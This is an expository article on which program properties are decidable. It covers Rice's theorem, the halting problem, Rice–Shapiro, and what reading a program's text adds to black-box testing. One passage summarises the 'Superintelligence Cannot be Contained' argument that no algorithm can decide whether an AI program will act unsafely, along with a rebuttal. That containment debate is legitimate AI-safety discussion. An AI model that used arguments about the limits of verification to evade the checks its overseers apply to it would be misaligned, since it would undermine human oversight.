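# Which properties of programs can be decided from their code or behaviour: Rice's theorem, resource limits, interaction history and the detection of minds and agents

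## Programs, the functions they compute, and what an examiner can see

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. Many of its best-known results concern questions about programs, such as whether a program will ever stop, whether it computes what its author intended, or whether two programs always give the same outputs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

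Rice's theorem concerns only the function a program computes, so it does not show that every interesting property of a program is undecidable. That function does not determine how much time and memory the program uses, what physical machine it runs on, or what earlier inputs it may have received. So before asking whether an algorithm could detect properties such as goals or consciousness in another system, we need to ask what those properties depend on and what the examiner can see, which might be the whole program or only a record of some of its outputs.

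### Program text and partial functions

Program text here means the complete written description of a program, which an examiner can read and run. Text is a finite string of symbols, so a fixed coding can turn it into a whole number, which computability theory calls an index of the function the program computes. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wrote machines as tables of instructions, spelled the tables out in seven symbols and replaced each symbol with a digit. One example, a four-instruction machine that prints 010101... for ever, becomes a 47-digit number. Turing then added an instruction that the machine never uses, which lengthened the number to 58 digits but did not change what the machine prints.

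The same trick works on any program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes a version in which the program adds some number m and then subtracts it. Each choice of m gives a new program text with the same outputs, so every function that has a program has infinitely many.

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs, but on some inputs it may never halt. For example, a program might look for the smallest number meeting some condition by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. If no number meets the condition, the program runs for ever and gives no output. The theory therefore works with partial functions, which may be undefined on some inputs. Two programs compute the same partial function when they halt on exactly the same inputs and give the same output on each of them.

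Two different programs can compute the same function. Suppose two programs each take a whole number n. The first returns 0 at once, and the second counts from 1 to n squared and then returns 0. On the input 1,000, the second program counts to a million before returning 0. Both programs compute the function that is 0 for every n.

The last concept we need is the universal machine, also from Turing's 1936 paper. It is a single program that takes the text of any other program, together with an input for it, and carries out that program's steps one by one. An interpreter for a modern programming language does the same job. An algorithm that receives a program's text can therefore run the program as well as inspect its symbols, and it can stop the run after any chosen number of steps.

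### Decidable, semi-decidable, and the halting problem

A property of programs is decidable if some algorithm halts with the correct yes or no on every program text. Many properties are decidable, and the Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* gives as examples whether a program has more than 150 symbols and whether it contains a "while" statement. A property is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts with yes exactly when the answer is yes, and may otherwise run forever. Both definitions also apply to questions about a program together with an input.

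They also assume that an algorithm can carry out the coding of programs as numbers. The lecture slides *Elementary Recursive Function Theory* include a warning about this. Suppose programs that halt were given even numbers and the rest odd numbers. The last digit of a program's number would then show whether it halts, but no algorithm could work out that number, because doing so would require deciding whether the program halts.

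The halting problem is the question of whether a given program halts on a given input. It is undecidable, and the proof is short. Suppose that someone had written a program H that decides it. H takes a program text p and an input x, always halts, and outputs yes if p halts on x and no if it does not. Now write a second program, Q, with H as a subroutine. Q takes one input, a program text p, and does the following:

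1. It runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs yes, Q goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs no, Q halts.

A program can take its own text as input, because that text is data like any other. If q is the text of Q, what happens when Q runs on q?

If Q halts on q, it reached step 3, so H output no, which means that Q does not halt on q. If Q does not halt on q, it is in the loop of step 2, because H always halts and so step 1 finishes. H therefore output yes, which means that Q halts on q. Both cases are impossible, and every part of Q other than H is easy to write, so H cannot exist.

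The proof rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program and input. For one particular program and input, a correct algorithm always exists, because either "print yes" or "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which.

Textbooks usually credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper. This is roughly fair, though Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the argument above in it. Turing's machines are designed to run for ever, printing digits. He did prove that no algorithm can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is nearly the same problem. If a program is modified to print a special mark just before it stops, then asking whether it halts becomes asking whether it prints that mark. Hamkins and Nenu trace the self-referential argument to Stephen Kleene's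 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" to Martin Davis's 1958 book.

The halting problem is semi-decidable. An algorithm can run the program on the input with the universal machine and output yes if the program halts. If the program never halts, the algorithm runs forever without giving an answer. Equivalently, "p halts on x within s steps" is decidable for any particular s, by running p on x for s steps and checking whether it has halted, and "p halts on x" means that this is true for some s.

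The opposite question, whether a program runs for ever, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could decide the halting problem by alternating steps of the two semi-deciding algorithms until one of them halted, as one eventually must. Hamkins and Nenu point out that some endless runs are still easy to detect. A program that returns to exactly the same state, with the same next instruction and the same memory contents, will repeat the same loop for ever, and an algorithm that records past states can detect this. Other programs, such as one that counts upwards without end, never halt and never repeat a state. It is easy to write a check that catches that particular program, but no algorithm catches every program of this kind.

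### Extensional and non-extensional properties

An extensional property is one that two programs always share if they compute the same partial function. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the definition in symbols. Write $\varphi_m$ for the partial function that program number m computes, and P for the set of programs that have the property. Then P is extensional if, for all m and n,

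$$\varphi_m = \varphi_n \implies (m \in P \iff n \in P).$$

Halting on the input 0 is an extensional property, because partial functions that are defined on different inputs are different functions. Having 17 among the outputs is also extensional. The third example, robustness, comes from Dantsin and Wolpert's subject, recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of inputs while carrying results forward from one item to the next. They call such a network robust if small changes in its input make only small changes in its output, so any two networks that compute the same function are equally robust.

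A property is non-extensional if two programs that compute the same function can differ on it. The literature often calls such properties "intensional", a term unrelated to intentions. Having more than 150 symbols is non-extensional, since adding unused code can make any program longer than that without changing the function it computes. Halting on the input 10 within fifty steps is also non-extensional, because a program that returns 0 at once does so, while one that counts to a hundred before returning 0 does not. Dantsin and Wolpert's example is running in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input.

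Whether a program halts when given its own text, the property that Q exploited, depends on the text as well as on the function the program computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this property among those that depend only on the function, but an example later in the same entry shows that this is a mistake. There is a program that halts on exactly one input, the number that encodes its own text. Padding the text gives a program with a different number that computes the same function. The padded program still halts only on the old number, so it does not halt when given its own number.

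The property is therefore non-extensional. It is also undecidable, because an algorithm that decided it could replace H in the proof above. So a non-extensional property may or may not be decidable. For example, whether a program has more than 150 symbols is decidable, but whether it halts on its own text is not.

### Text, black box, transcript

Everything so far concerns what a property depends on. What the examiner can see is a separate question with three cases.

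An examiner with the program text has a complete description of the program, and can run it on any input and watch each step. An examiner with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the text. This examiner can choose each input based on earlier outputs, but may wait forever if the program does not halt. They could tell the two programs that return 0 apart only with a clock, which would count as extra equipment. An examiner with a transcript has only a finite record of inputs and outputs and cannot add to it.

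Suppose the transcript shows that a program returned 0 on the inputs 3, 7 and 10. The function that is 0 everywhere fits this record, as does the function that is 0 up to 10 and 1 from 11 on, so the transcript does not settle what the program returns on 11. Infinitely many other functions also fit, and each has infinitely many programs. An examiner with black-box access could try 11, but would still have only finite evidence at any given moment. In *On the Information Carried by Programs About the Objects they Compute*, Hoyrup and Rojas (2017) make the same observation about a machine that reads an endless description of an object piece by piece. Whatever finite part the machine has read is also correct for infinitely many other objects, whereas a program for the object specifies it completely from the start.

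These distinctions matter when a property is called "undecidable from input-output behaviour", as often happens in discussions of Rice's theorem. *Elementary Recursive Function Theory* similarly states that "all nontrivial properties of the input/output behavior of programs are undecidable". This is correct as a claim that an algorithm given a program's text cannot decide whether the program's behaviour has such a property. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that an examiner who only watches the behaviour cannot decide the property. The two claims have different proofs, and one can hold without the other.

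The property of returning 0 on every input shows how the proofs differ. For simplicity, this example covers only programs that halt on every input. If a black-box examiner tries a thousand inputs and gets 0 each time, the next input might still give 1, and the same is true however many inputs the examiner tries. This argument uses nothing from computability theory, and it would also apply to an examiner with unlimited computing power.

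An examiner who can read a program's text faces a different obstacle. The text determines whether the program always returns 0, but no general method can work out the answer for every program. Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that, on input n, runs p on x for n steps and returns 1 if p has halted by then and 0 otherwise. The new program always halts, and it returns 0 on every input exactly when p never halts on x. An algorithm that could decide from their texts which programs always return 0 would therefore decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

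Both claims are true for this property, but for others only the claim about watching is true. Anyone who has the text can carry out every black-box test by running the program, so whatever black-box testing can decide is also decidable from the text. Some properties can be decided from the text but not by black-box testing. One is the number of symbols in a program, which a reader can count but no series of inputs and outputs reveals. Another is whether a program takes more than fifty steps on the input 10. A reader of the text can run it for fifty steps and see whether it has stopped, but a black-box examiner who submits 10 to either of the two programs that return 0 gets 0 back and learns nothing about the counting.

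## What Rice's theorem says and what it leaves open

Rice's theorem has two conditions. Let P be a property of programs, and suppose that:

1. P is non-trivial, so at least one program has P and at least one lacks it.
2. P is extensional, so two programs that compute the same partial function either both have P or both lack it.

Then P is undecidable. The Open Logic Project puts this in terms of sets of functions. If C is a set of partial functions that programs can compute, and the set of program numbers

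$$\{\,n : \varphi_n \in C\,\}$$

is decidable, then C is either empty or contains every such function.

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of the set of values a program outputs. This set is slightly coarser than the function the program computes, because it leaves out which input leads to which value. The modern version also covers properties of the function itself, such as "returns 5 on input 0". Rice also gave a strong informal reading, that no general method can extract any information at all about the set from the program. He immediately added that there will be "special methods for particular functions", which people who misuse the theorem usually forget.

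### The proof

The proof shows that a decider for P could be used to decide the halting problem. This version follows the University of Illinois lecture notes *Undecidability* (2016). Suppose that an algorithm A decides P and, for now, that programs that never halt on any input lack P. These programs all compute the same function, which is undefined everywhere, so they all have P or all lack it. Since P is non-trivial, some program Y has it.

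Now take any program M and any input w. To find out whether M halts on w, write a new program N that does the following on input x:

1. It runs M on w and discards the result.
2. It runs Y on x and returns whatever Y returns.

If M halts on w, then N always reaches step 2 and computes the same function as Y, so N has P. If M does not halt on w, then N never gets past step 1 on any input, so N lacks P. A therefore answers yes to the text of N exactly when M halts on w. We can write N by pasting M, w and Y into a template, without running N. A would therefore let us decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so A cannot exist.

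The step from "N computes the same function as Y" to "N has P" is valid only if P is extensional. It fails for the property "halts within 100 steps on input 0", because N runs M first and may take much longer than Y.

Programs that never halt can also have P. Boaz Barak's textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* uses the example of monotonicity. A program is monotone if changing some bits of its input from 0 to 1 never changes its output from 1 to 0. A program that never halts is monotone because it has no outputs. If we choose a monotone program as Y, then N is monotone whether or not M halts on w, so A's answer doesn't tell us whether M halts on w.

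So we choose a Y that is not monotone, such as the program that returns 1 if its input contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Changing its input from 10 to 11 changes its output from 1 to 0. With this Y, N is monotone exactly when M does not halt on w, so a "no" from A means that M halts. The same argument works for every non-trivial extensional property that never-halting programs have, if we choose a Y without the property and swap A's answers.

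*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves the theorem without needing to check whether programs that never halt have P. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for telling whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. For example, $x^2 - y^2 - z^2 - 1 = 0$ has the solution $x = 1$, $y = z = 0$, while $x^2 + 1 = 0$ has none. Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich showed, in work completed in 1970, that no algorithm can do this for every such equation.

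Given a polynomial, Brossard writes two programs that both search for a solution. If they find one, the first then behaves like a program that has P, and the second like a program that lacks it. A decider for P must therefore give the two programs different answers if there is a solution. If there is none, both programs search forever and compute the same function, so the decider must give them the same answer. Comparing the two answers would solve Hilbert's tenth problem.

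Brossard checked the proof with the proof assistant Rocq. It is valid in intuitionistic logic, where a proof may not assume that a statement is either true or false without showing which. A reduction from the halting problem would also avoid the mirror argument, without polynomials, if it used two programs that run M on w instead of searching for a solution.

### Which properties the theorem covers

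The five properties below are all non-trivial, so whether Rice's theorem applies depends only on whether they are extensional.

| Property | Extensional? | Does the theorem apply? | Decidable from the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is defined on every input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outputs 17 on some input | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contains a loop instruction | No | No | Yes |
| Halts within 100 steps on input 0 | No | No | Yes |
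| Never writes to memory cell 5 | No | No | No |

A program that returns 17 at once has both of the extensional properties, and a program that never halts has neither, so by Rice's theorem both properties are undecidable. The University of Illinois notes use the theorem to show that other properties are undecidable too, such as accepting exactly three strings, accepting every palindrome, and accepting the same inputs as some fixed program. So even with a correct program to compare against, no algorithm can decide for every other program whether it accepts the same inputs.

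Containing a loop instruction is a fact about the text, and a search of the text settles it. Of the two programs in the previous section that return 0 on every input, only the one that counts first has a loop. To decide whether a program halts within 100 steps on input 0, run it for 100 steps. (Other questions about running time are harder, and some have their own versions of Rice's theorem.)

The property of never writing to memory cell 5, on any input, is not extensional either. If a program returns 0 on every input without using cell 5, we can add an instruction at the start that writes a 0 there. The new program computes the same function but lacks the property.

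Rice's theorem therefore does not apply, but the property is still undecidable, as is halting on the program's own text. For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that ignores its own input and runs M on w through an interpreter that never writes to cell 5. If M halts, the program writes a 0 to cell 5. The program never writes to cell 5 exactly when M never halts on w, so deciding the property would decide the halting problem. The course reading *CSC 341: Rice's Theorem* (Osera, 2022) gives a similar example, a machine that writes a 0 to its tape on some input.

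### What finite evidence can confirm

"Outputs 17 on some input" and "is defined on every input" are both undecidable, but only the first is semi-decidable. An algorithm can look for a 17 by running the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps on each of 0 and 1, then for three steps on each of 0, 1 and 2, and so on. It limits the steps because a run on one input might never end, and the other inputs would then never be tried. If the program outputs 17 on any input, the algorithm will eventually find it and answer yes. The same method does not work for "is defined on every input", because there are always more inputs to check.

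The Rice–Shapiro theorem generalises this. A function matches a finite table of inputs and outputs if it gives the listed output for every input in the table. An extensional property is semi-decidable if and only if some algorithm can generate a list of finite tables such that the programs with the property are exactly those whose functions match at least one table. The list may be infinite. For "outputs 17 on some input", it consists of the table that sends 0 to 17, the table that sends 1 to 17, and so on.

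Working with sets of outputs, Rice proved in 1953 that every such list gives a semi-decidable property, and he conjectured that every semi-decidable property arises in this way. The conjecture was correct, and the theorem is named after both Rice and Norman Shapiro. Course notes from the University of Padua call these properties "finitary". Having at least two outputs is one of their examples, while computing the factorial function is not finitary.

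To see why finite evidence has to be enough, suppose that an algorithm S semi-decides "is defined on every input". Given a program M and an input w, we can build a program that, on input n, runs M on w for n steps, then loops forever if M has halted and returns 0 otherwise. If M never halts on w, the new program returns 0 on every input, so S accepts it. If M halts after k steps, the new program is defined only on inputs below k, so S must not accept it. S would then semi-decide whether M runs forever on w, which no algorithm can do. The same construction works for any property that some function has but none of its restrictions to finitely many inputs has.

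The theorem also implies that if a program has a semi-decidable property, so does any program that gives the same outputs and also halts on more inputs. The property "outputs 17 on some input and never outputs 3" fails this test, because a program that has output 17 may still output 3 on another input. For example, suppose a program returns 17 on input 0, runs M on w on input 1 and returns 3 if M halts, and loops on every other input. This program has the property exactly when M never halts on w, so the property is not semi-decidable.

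The remaining requirement is that an algorithm can generate the list. Rauzy's *Exercise sheet no. 3 for Computability in mathematics* suggests using all the finite pieces that themselves have the property. To find them, an algorithm turns every finite table into a small program that looks up its answers and runs for ever on inputs not in the table. It then runs the semi-deciding algorithm on all these programs, a few steps at a time, and lists each table for which the answer is yes.

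Some properties fail only this requirement. One is "halts on at least one number n such that program n never halts on its own text". Halting on one such number is enough to give a program this property, but no algorithm can list exactly these numbers, because listing them would semi-decide whether a program never halts on its own text, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem follows quickly from Rice–Shapiro. If P is decidable, then P and its negation are both semi-decidable. Programs that never halt have one of these two properties, and the only finite piece of their function is the empty table, so the empty table must be on the list for that property. But the empty table is a finite piece of every function, so every program has the property, and P is trivial. The same reasoning shows that "is undefined on some input" is not semi-decidable, since programs that never halt have this property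 and some other programs do not. The property "is defined on every input" is not semi-decidable either.

In his own proof, Rice showed that if a non-trivial property of output sets is semi-decidable, the set of all whole numbers has it. That set cannot have both a property and its negation, so at most one of the two is semi-decidable.

### One program and every program

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* shows how people overstate the theorem. It discusses thought experiments in which one agent studies another's source code to find out how the other makes decisions. The post argues that Rice's theorem makes this impossible, and that an agent could not even determine how it makes decisions itself by reading its own code.

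Rice's theorem implies that every algorithm for deciding P fails on some program, which may differ between algorithms. The post's argument is mistaken because it requires a single program on which every algorithm fails. No such program exists, since an algorithm that always answers yes or one that always answers no will be right about any given program. A reply to the post made the similar but more useful point that anyone can prove that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts.

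The post's argument has two more problems. First, an agent can compare another program's text with its own symbol by symbol, and if they match, the two programs compute the same function. Equivalence is undecidable in general only for programs with different texts. Second, the way an agent makes decisions may not be an extensional property. Two programs might always make the same choices but reach them in different ways, and if the property depends on how they reach them, Rice's theorem does not apply.

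In another forum discussion, someone cited the theorem as showing that, for most algorithms, the only way to be certain what they will do is to run them step by step. A commenter with a doctorate in programming languages replied with the example of predicting whether a real mouse called Crumbs will walk into a humane trap. Every algorithm for predicting whether a program will output "walks into trap" must fail on some program, but the theorem doesn't specify which one, so we cannot assume that it is the program in the mouse's brain.

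The commenter described the kind of program that the theorem does provide, which runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. Crumbs does not do that. And we want to know what Crumbs will do today, whereas the theorem concerns programs that may run for any length of time. Given a program for the mouse, we could run it for a fixed number of steps and look. The person who had cited Rice's theorem then removed it from the post. (Crumbs did walk into the trap.)

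The same issue came up in a debate about AI safety, when Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can decide whether a program will ever do something unsafe. Their argument is close to the proof above. It uses a program that runs an arbitrary program and then calls an unsafe function, which it reaches only if the arbitrary program halts.

Journalists took this to mean that nobody could design complex AI systems that are safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge answered in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers study particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs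 as part of its own operation. CSER replied that designers could build the machine not to do this. Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

I think this reply is right about the theorem, but it doesn't make particular programs easy.

 

Barak's textbook gives a few lines of Python that check each even number from 4 upwards and halt if they find one that is not the sum of two primes. The program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

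There are also limits on what anyone can prove about particular programs. For any proof system that never proves a false statement and whose proofs an algorithm can check, there is a program that runs for ever but that the system cannot prove does so. If there were no such program, an algorithm could semi-decide whether a program runs for ever by searching through all possible proofs, which no algorithm can do. A stronger system of the same kind may be able to prove that this program runs for ever, but it will fail for some other program.

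### Analysers that may answer "unknown", and programs written to be checked

A decider must always halt with a correct "yes" or "no". Practical tools can always halt and never be wrong because they have a third answer, "unknown". Rice's theorem does not rule these tools out. Even an analyser that always answers "unknown" is never wrong, and useful analysers give a definite answer for many of the programs people write.

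Osera's example is the Java compiler, which checks that a program gives each local variable a value before using it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this will always happen when it runs, so the compiler uses a stricter test. Osera wrote one method that always returns true and another that sets x to 5 if the first returns true, and then prints x. This code works, but the compiler rejects it because x "might not have been initialized". The compiler catches every real case of the error, but it also rejects some correct code, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

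Such tools can always be improved. If an analyser answers "unknown" for some program, we can add the right answer as a special case, and the new analyser is strictly better. For a non-trivial extensional property this process never ends, because an analyser with no unknowns left would decide the property, which Rice's theorem rules out. Osera describes a similar result for compilers that make programs more efficient. A perfect one would reduce every program that does nothing but run for ever to the same minimal endless loop, so we could detect such programs by looking at its output. No general method can detect them, so no compiler is perfect and a better one can always be written.

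Another approach is to restrict which programs people can write. A reply to the post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* mentions the languages Coq (now called Rocq) and Idris, whose checkers can reject any program they cannot prove will halt, so every program that passes does halt.

If a checker accepts only programs that halt on every input, there are some functions that no accepted program can compute. One example uses a list of the accepted programs that take and return whole numbers. On input n, the function runs the nth program on the list on n and adds 1 to the result. An ordinary program can compute this function, and it is defined on every input. But for every n, its result on n differs from that of the nth accepted program, so no accepted program computes it.

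If we know that a program always halts, some other questions become easy too. For example, we can find out whether it returns 5 on input 0 by running it. But many questions remain undecidable. Rice showed that his result about output sets still holds when the algorithm is given only programs that halt on every input. For example, no algorithm can decide which of these programs always return 0. The previous section's proof still applies because the programs it builds all halt on every input.

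For questions like these, a programmer can supply a proof with the program. Finding a proof may be hard, and no algorithm succeeds in every case, but checking that each step of a finished proof follows the rules is mechanical. CSER cites an operating system that engineers have proved correct in this way, and notes that programmers can make proofs easier by writing their code with verification in mind.

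## What reading the program adds to testing it as a black box

A correctness proof is about a program's text, so an examiner who has only a transcript can't use one. Infinitely many functions fit any transcript, and the transcript also doesn't show how the program found its answers. A lookup table that stores each tested input with its answer, and returns 0 for any other input, would have passed the same tests. More tests would expose this table, but a larger one would pass those too.

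### How long a lookup table has to be

The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes how to rule out a lookup table when the examiner knows the program's length. A table needs room for every input-output pair in the transcript, while a program that computes its answers stays the same length however many inputs we try.

The table can save room by storing short codes, with a small program to translate them back. Suppose there were N tests, so that the table has 2N entries (N inputs and N outputs), and that the i-th distinct string appears $n_i$ times with a code of $\ell_i$ bits. The program has to be able to tell where one code ends and the next begins. The Kraft–McMillan inequality says that this is possible only if $\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$, so the codes cannot all be short. The best choice is $\ell_i = \log_2(2N/n_i)$, and the whole table therefore takes at least

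$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{2N}{n_i}$$

bits. If all the entries differ, this is $2N \log_2 2N$.

The post's example is a box that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string of bits. Suppose we know that its program has at most 100,000 bits. We test it on 4,096 different strings, none of which ends in a thousand zeros, so no input is also an output. A table of these inputs and outputs would have 8,192 different entries and need at least 8,192 × 13 = 106,496 bits, so the program is too short to be such a table.

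The bound depends on the choice of tests. If a box gave the same answer to all 4,096 inputs, the code for that answer could be a single bit, and the bound would fall to 57,344 bits. The bound also depends on the post's definition of a table, which requires it to store every input and every output. If the inputs come in a regular order, a program could store only the outputs and find each one by its position. It would need at least 4,096 × 12 = 49,152 bits, so we would need more tests to exclude it.

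Commenters on the post objected that most real programs mix calculation with tables. For example, a program might find the last digit of a number and then look up the square of that digit in a table with ten entries. The size test cannot exclude this program, which is short and works for every input. The post's author was happy to say that it computes the function, because it does not store a separate answer for each input. Excluding a table also doesn't tell us which function the box computes, since it may do something else with the next string. (Whether a system that looks up its answers could have a mind is a separate question, which comes later.)

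The size limit is information about the program's text, since padding can lengthen a program without changing its outputs. For extensional properties, this limit is almost the only useful information that the text adds.

### Deciding properties of programs that always halt

For arbitrary programs, reading the text does not make any more extensional properties decidable. Hoyrup and Rojas present Rice's theorem this way. A black-box examiner can have many queries running at once, but some boxes never answer any of them. To decide a property of such a box, the examiner must eventually give a verdict without seeing any output. Any other box that had not answered by then would get the same verdict, so the examiner can decide only trivial properties. By Rice's theorem, an examiner with the text can do no better. The Rice–Shapiro theorem gives the same result for semi-decidable properties, because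 a black-box examiner can also wait for the outputs to match one of the finite tables on the list.

If we know that a program halts on every input, black-box testing can decide some non-trivial properties, such as whether it returns 5 on input 0. The number of queries can depend on the answers. *On the possibility of a Rice-like Theorem for primite recursive functions* (Matos, 2015) gives an example in which the tester submits 0, calls the output n, and then checks whether the outputs on 1 to n are all prime. This always takes finitely many queries, but no fixed number is enough for every program.

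Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield in 1957, and Tseitin in 1962, proved that for programs that halt on every input, reading the text also makes no more extensional properties decidable than black-box testing does. If an algorithm decides an extensional property from the text of any such program, then some procedure decides the same property by black-box testing and always stops after finitely many queries. This holds whatever the algorithm does when given other programs.

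The proof uses programs that refer to their own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. It also uses functions that are 0 from some input onwards, which I will call eventually zero. A finite table describes each such function, so an algorithm can list them all and write a program for each.

1. Suppose that a program that always halts computes f, and that f has P. Then for any m, some eventually zero function has P and agrees with f on all inputs below m. To find one, write a program p that returns f(t) on input t if t is below m, or if M has not answered yes to p's own text within t steps. Otherwise p returns 0. If M never answered yes, p would compute f, which has P, so M would be wrong. M therefore answers yes at some point, and p returns 0 on all large enough inputs. Since M is right about p, its function has P. The same argument works for functions that lack P.

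2. Now take any program text g and write a program q. On input t, q returns g(t) if M has not answered yes to q's own text within t steps. If M answers yes after n steps, then on every input from n onwards q looks for an eventually zero function that agrees with g below n and lacks P according to M. It copies the first one it finds. Suppose that M does answer yes and that g halts on every input below n. If the search succeeded, q would compute a function that lacks P, although M had answered yes to q. So the search fails, and every eventually zero function that agrees with g below n has P. By step 1, so does every other function that agrees with g below n and has an always-halting program.

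3. The outputs of g below n are therefore a finite table that proves P. An examiner can generate these tables from all program texts, a few steps at a time, along with similar tables that prove the absence of P, and compare each one with the box. The text inside the box is one of the texts that the examiner goes through. If its function has P, M must answer yes to the q built from it, since otherwise q would compute the same function. A matching table therefore turns up eventually, and likewise if the function lacks P.

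No finite number of queries can establish that a program returns 0 on every input. For programs that always halt, the theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide this from the program's text either, so we don't need a separate reduction from the halting problem.

None of this applies to non-extensional properties, such as whether a program contains a loop. The theorem also ignores cost. The examiner may have to go through an enormous number of texts to settle something that a reader could see at a glance. (According to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Borchert and Stephan began the search for versions of Rice's theorem that take cost into account.)

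### Friedberg's exception

Some properties are semi-decidable from a program's text but not by black-box testing. In 1958 Friedberg found one such property, for functions with always-halting programs. Hoyrup and Rojas explain it using compressible numbers. Here, a number is compressible if some program that prints it is at least two bits shorter than the number written in binary. A function has Friedberg's property if it is 0 everywhere, or if the first input on which it is not 0 is compressible.

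Some numbers of every length cannot be compressed, because there are $2^k$ numbers with k + 1 binary digits but only $2^k - 1$ programs with fewer than k bits, and each program prints at most one number.

To semi-decide the property, a black-box examiner must at some point accept a box that has returned only 0s. By then it has tried only finitely many inputs, and the first non-zero output could still come on a later, incompressible input. So the examiner would also accept some functions that lack the property.

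An examiner who has the program's text can avoid this mistake. Suppose the text has 1,000 bits, and adding instructions to run it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print the first input with a non-zero output, brings the total to 1,200 bits. If the number this enlarged program prints has 1,202 or more binary digits, that number is compressible, so the examiner needs to try only inputs with up to 1,201 digits. If all those inputs give 0, the function has the property, whether or not a non-zero output comes later. Otherwise, the examiner takes the first input with a non-zero output and runs all sufficiently short programs in parallel to see whether one prints it.

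The examiner has more than $10^{361}$ inputs to try, but the number is finite and known in advance. The result does not contradict the theorem about decidable properties, because Friedberg's property is not decidable. If the first such input is not compressible, the search for a short program may never end.

### Why a size limit is enough

The examiner in this example read the text only to find its length and learned everything else by running the program. Hoyrup and Rojas proved that the same holds for every property P of functions with always-halting programs. P is semi-decidable from the text exactly when a black-box examiner can semi-decide it while also knowing some upper bound on the size of the shortest program for the function. The bound can be far too high, and the program in the box may be longer than the bound.

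Their proof also builds programs that refer to themselves. Suppose that M semi-decides P from the text, and that the function in the box has a program of at most k bits. Any two program texts a and b can be joined into a combined program that, on input x, first runs M on its own text for x steps. If M has accepted by then, the combined program behaves like b on x, and otherwise like a. The examiner works through all texts a in parallel. For each a, the examiner waits until M has accepted the combined programs for all texts b of at most k bits, and sets n to the largest number of steps M took. The examiner then compares a with the box on all inputs below n, and accepts the box if they agree.

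Suppose they do agree. Some text b computes the function in the box, and so does the combined program for that b, because a and the box agree up to the point where the program switches to b. M accepted this combined program, so the function has P. Conversely, suppose the function in the box has P, and let a be one of its texts. M must accept every combined program for this a, because one that M never accepted would behave like a forever and so would have P. The examiner therefore accepts the box.

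Besides functions on whole numbers, the result covers real numbers, sets of whole numbers, and points of any "effective topological space", which is roughly any collection of objects that we can tell apart using a list of finite observations. It holds for deciding and semi-deciding properties and for computing one such object from another. It also holds when the examiner may revise a verdict up to a fixed number of times.

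For partial functions, reading the program's text doesn't let an examiner decide or semi-decide any more properties, but it can help an examiner who is allowed to revise a verdict. In 1984 Selivanov found a property for which an examiner with the text can start with "no", change to "yes" at most once and back to "no" at most once, and always end with the right verdict. No black-box examiner can do this without being given a limit on the program's size.

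Hoyrup and Rojas also found that the equivalence fails for some versions of a task that takes a partial function as input and asks for a description of an open set of infinite sequences. In these cases, the program's text is strictly more useful than a black box with a limit on the program's size. A set of sequences is open if some finite part of each member is enough to show that it belongs. The collection of these open sets is not an effective topological space. Hoyrup and Rojas left open whether the equivalence can also fail when the input function is defined everywhere.

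A limit on a program's size still gives the examiner much less information than the program's text. No general method can turn a black box and a size limit into a program for the box's function, even if the examiner knows that the box contains one of two particular programs. The first program always returns 0. The second returns 0 on input t if some program i has not halted on its own text within t steps, and 1 if it has. If a general method existed, we could apply it to a box that always returns 0, and it would produce a program after checking inputs no larger than some number u. If i halted after more than u steps, a box containing the second program would give the same outputs on those inputs, so the method would produce the same program, which would be wrong for that box. Therefore i halts within u steps or not at all, and running it for u steps would show whether it halts, which no general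 method can determine.

The examiner can still guess the first program and switch to the second if the box ever returns 1. The guess changes at most once and is wrong for only a finite time, but if the box keeps returning 0, the examiner may never find out whether the guess will change.

### Languages in which every program halts

So far the programs have come from an ordinary programming language, and someone has told the examiner that they halt. Some languages allow only programs that halt. In the Loop language, for example, a program must set the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts. Loop programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include addition, multiplication, powers and most other functions that people calculate in practice.

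Rice's theorem is false for Loop programs, since running the program on 0 decides whether f(0) = 3. But it is undecidable whether f is 0 everywhere. The earlier proof carries over because each program it builds, given input n, only runs another program for n steps, which a Loop program can do.

Other questions become easier but remain undecidable. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) considers whether a function has exactly one output value. For arbitrary programs, neither this property nor its negation is semi-decidable. For Loop programs, the negation is semi-decidable, since we can try inputs until two outputs differ.

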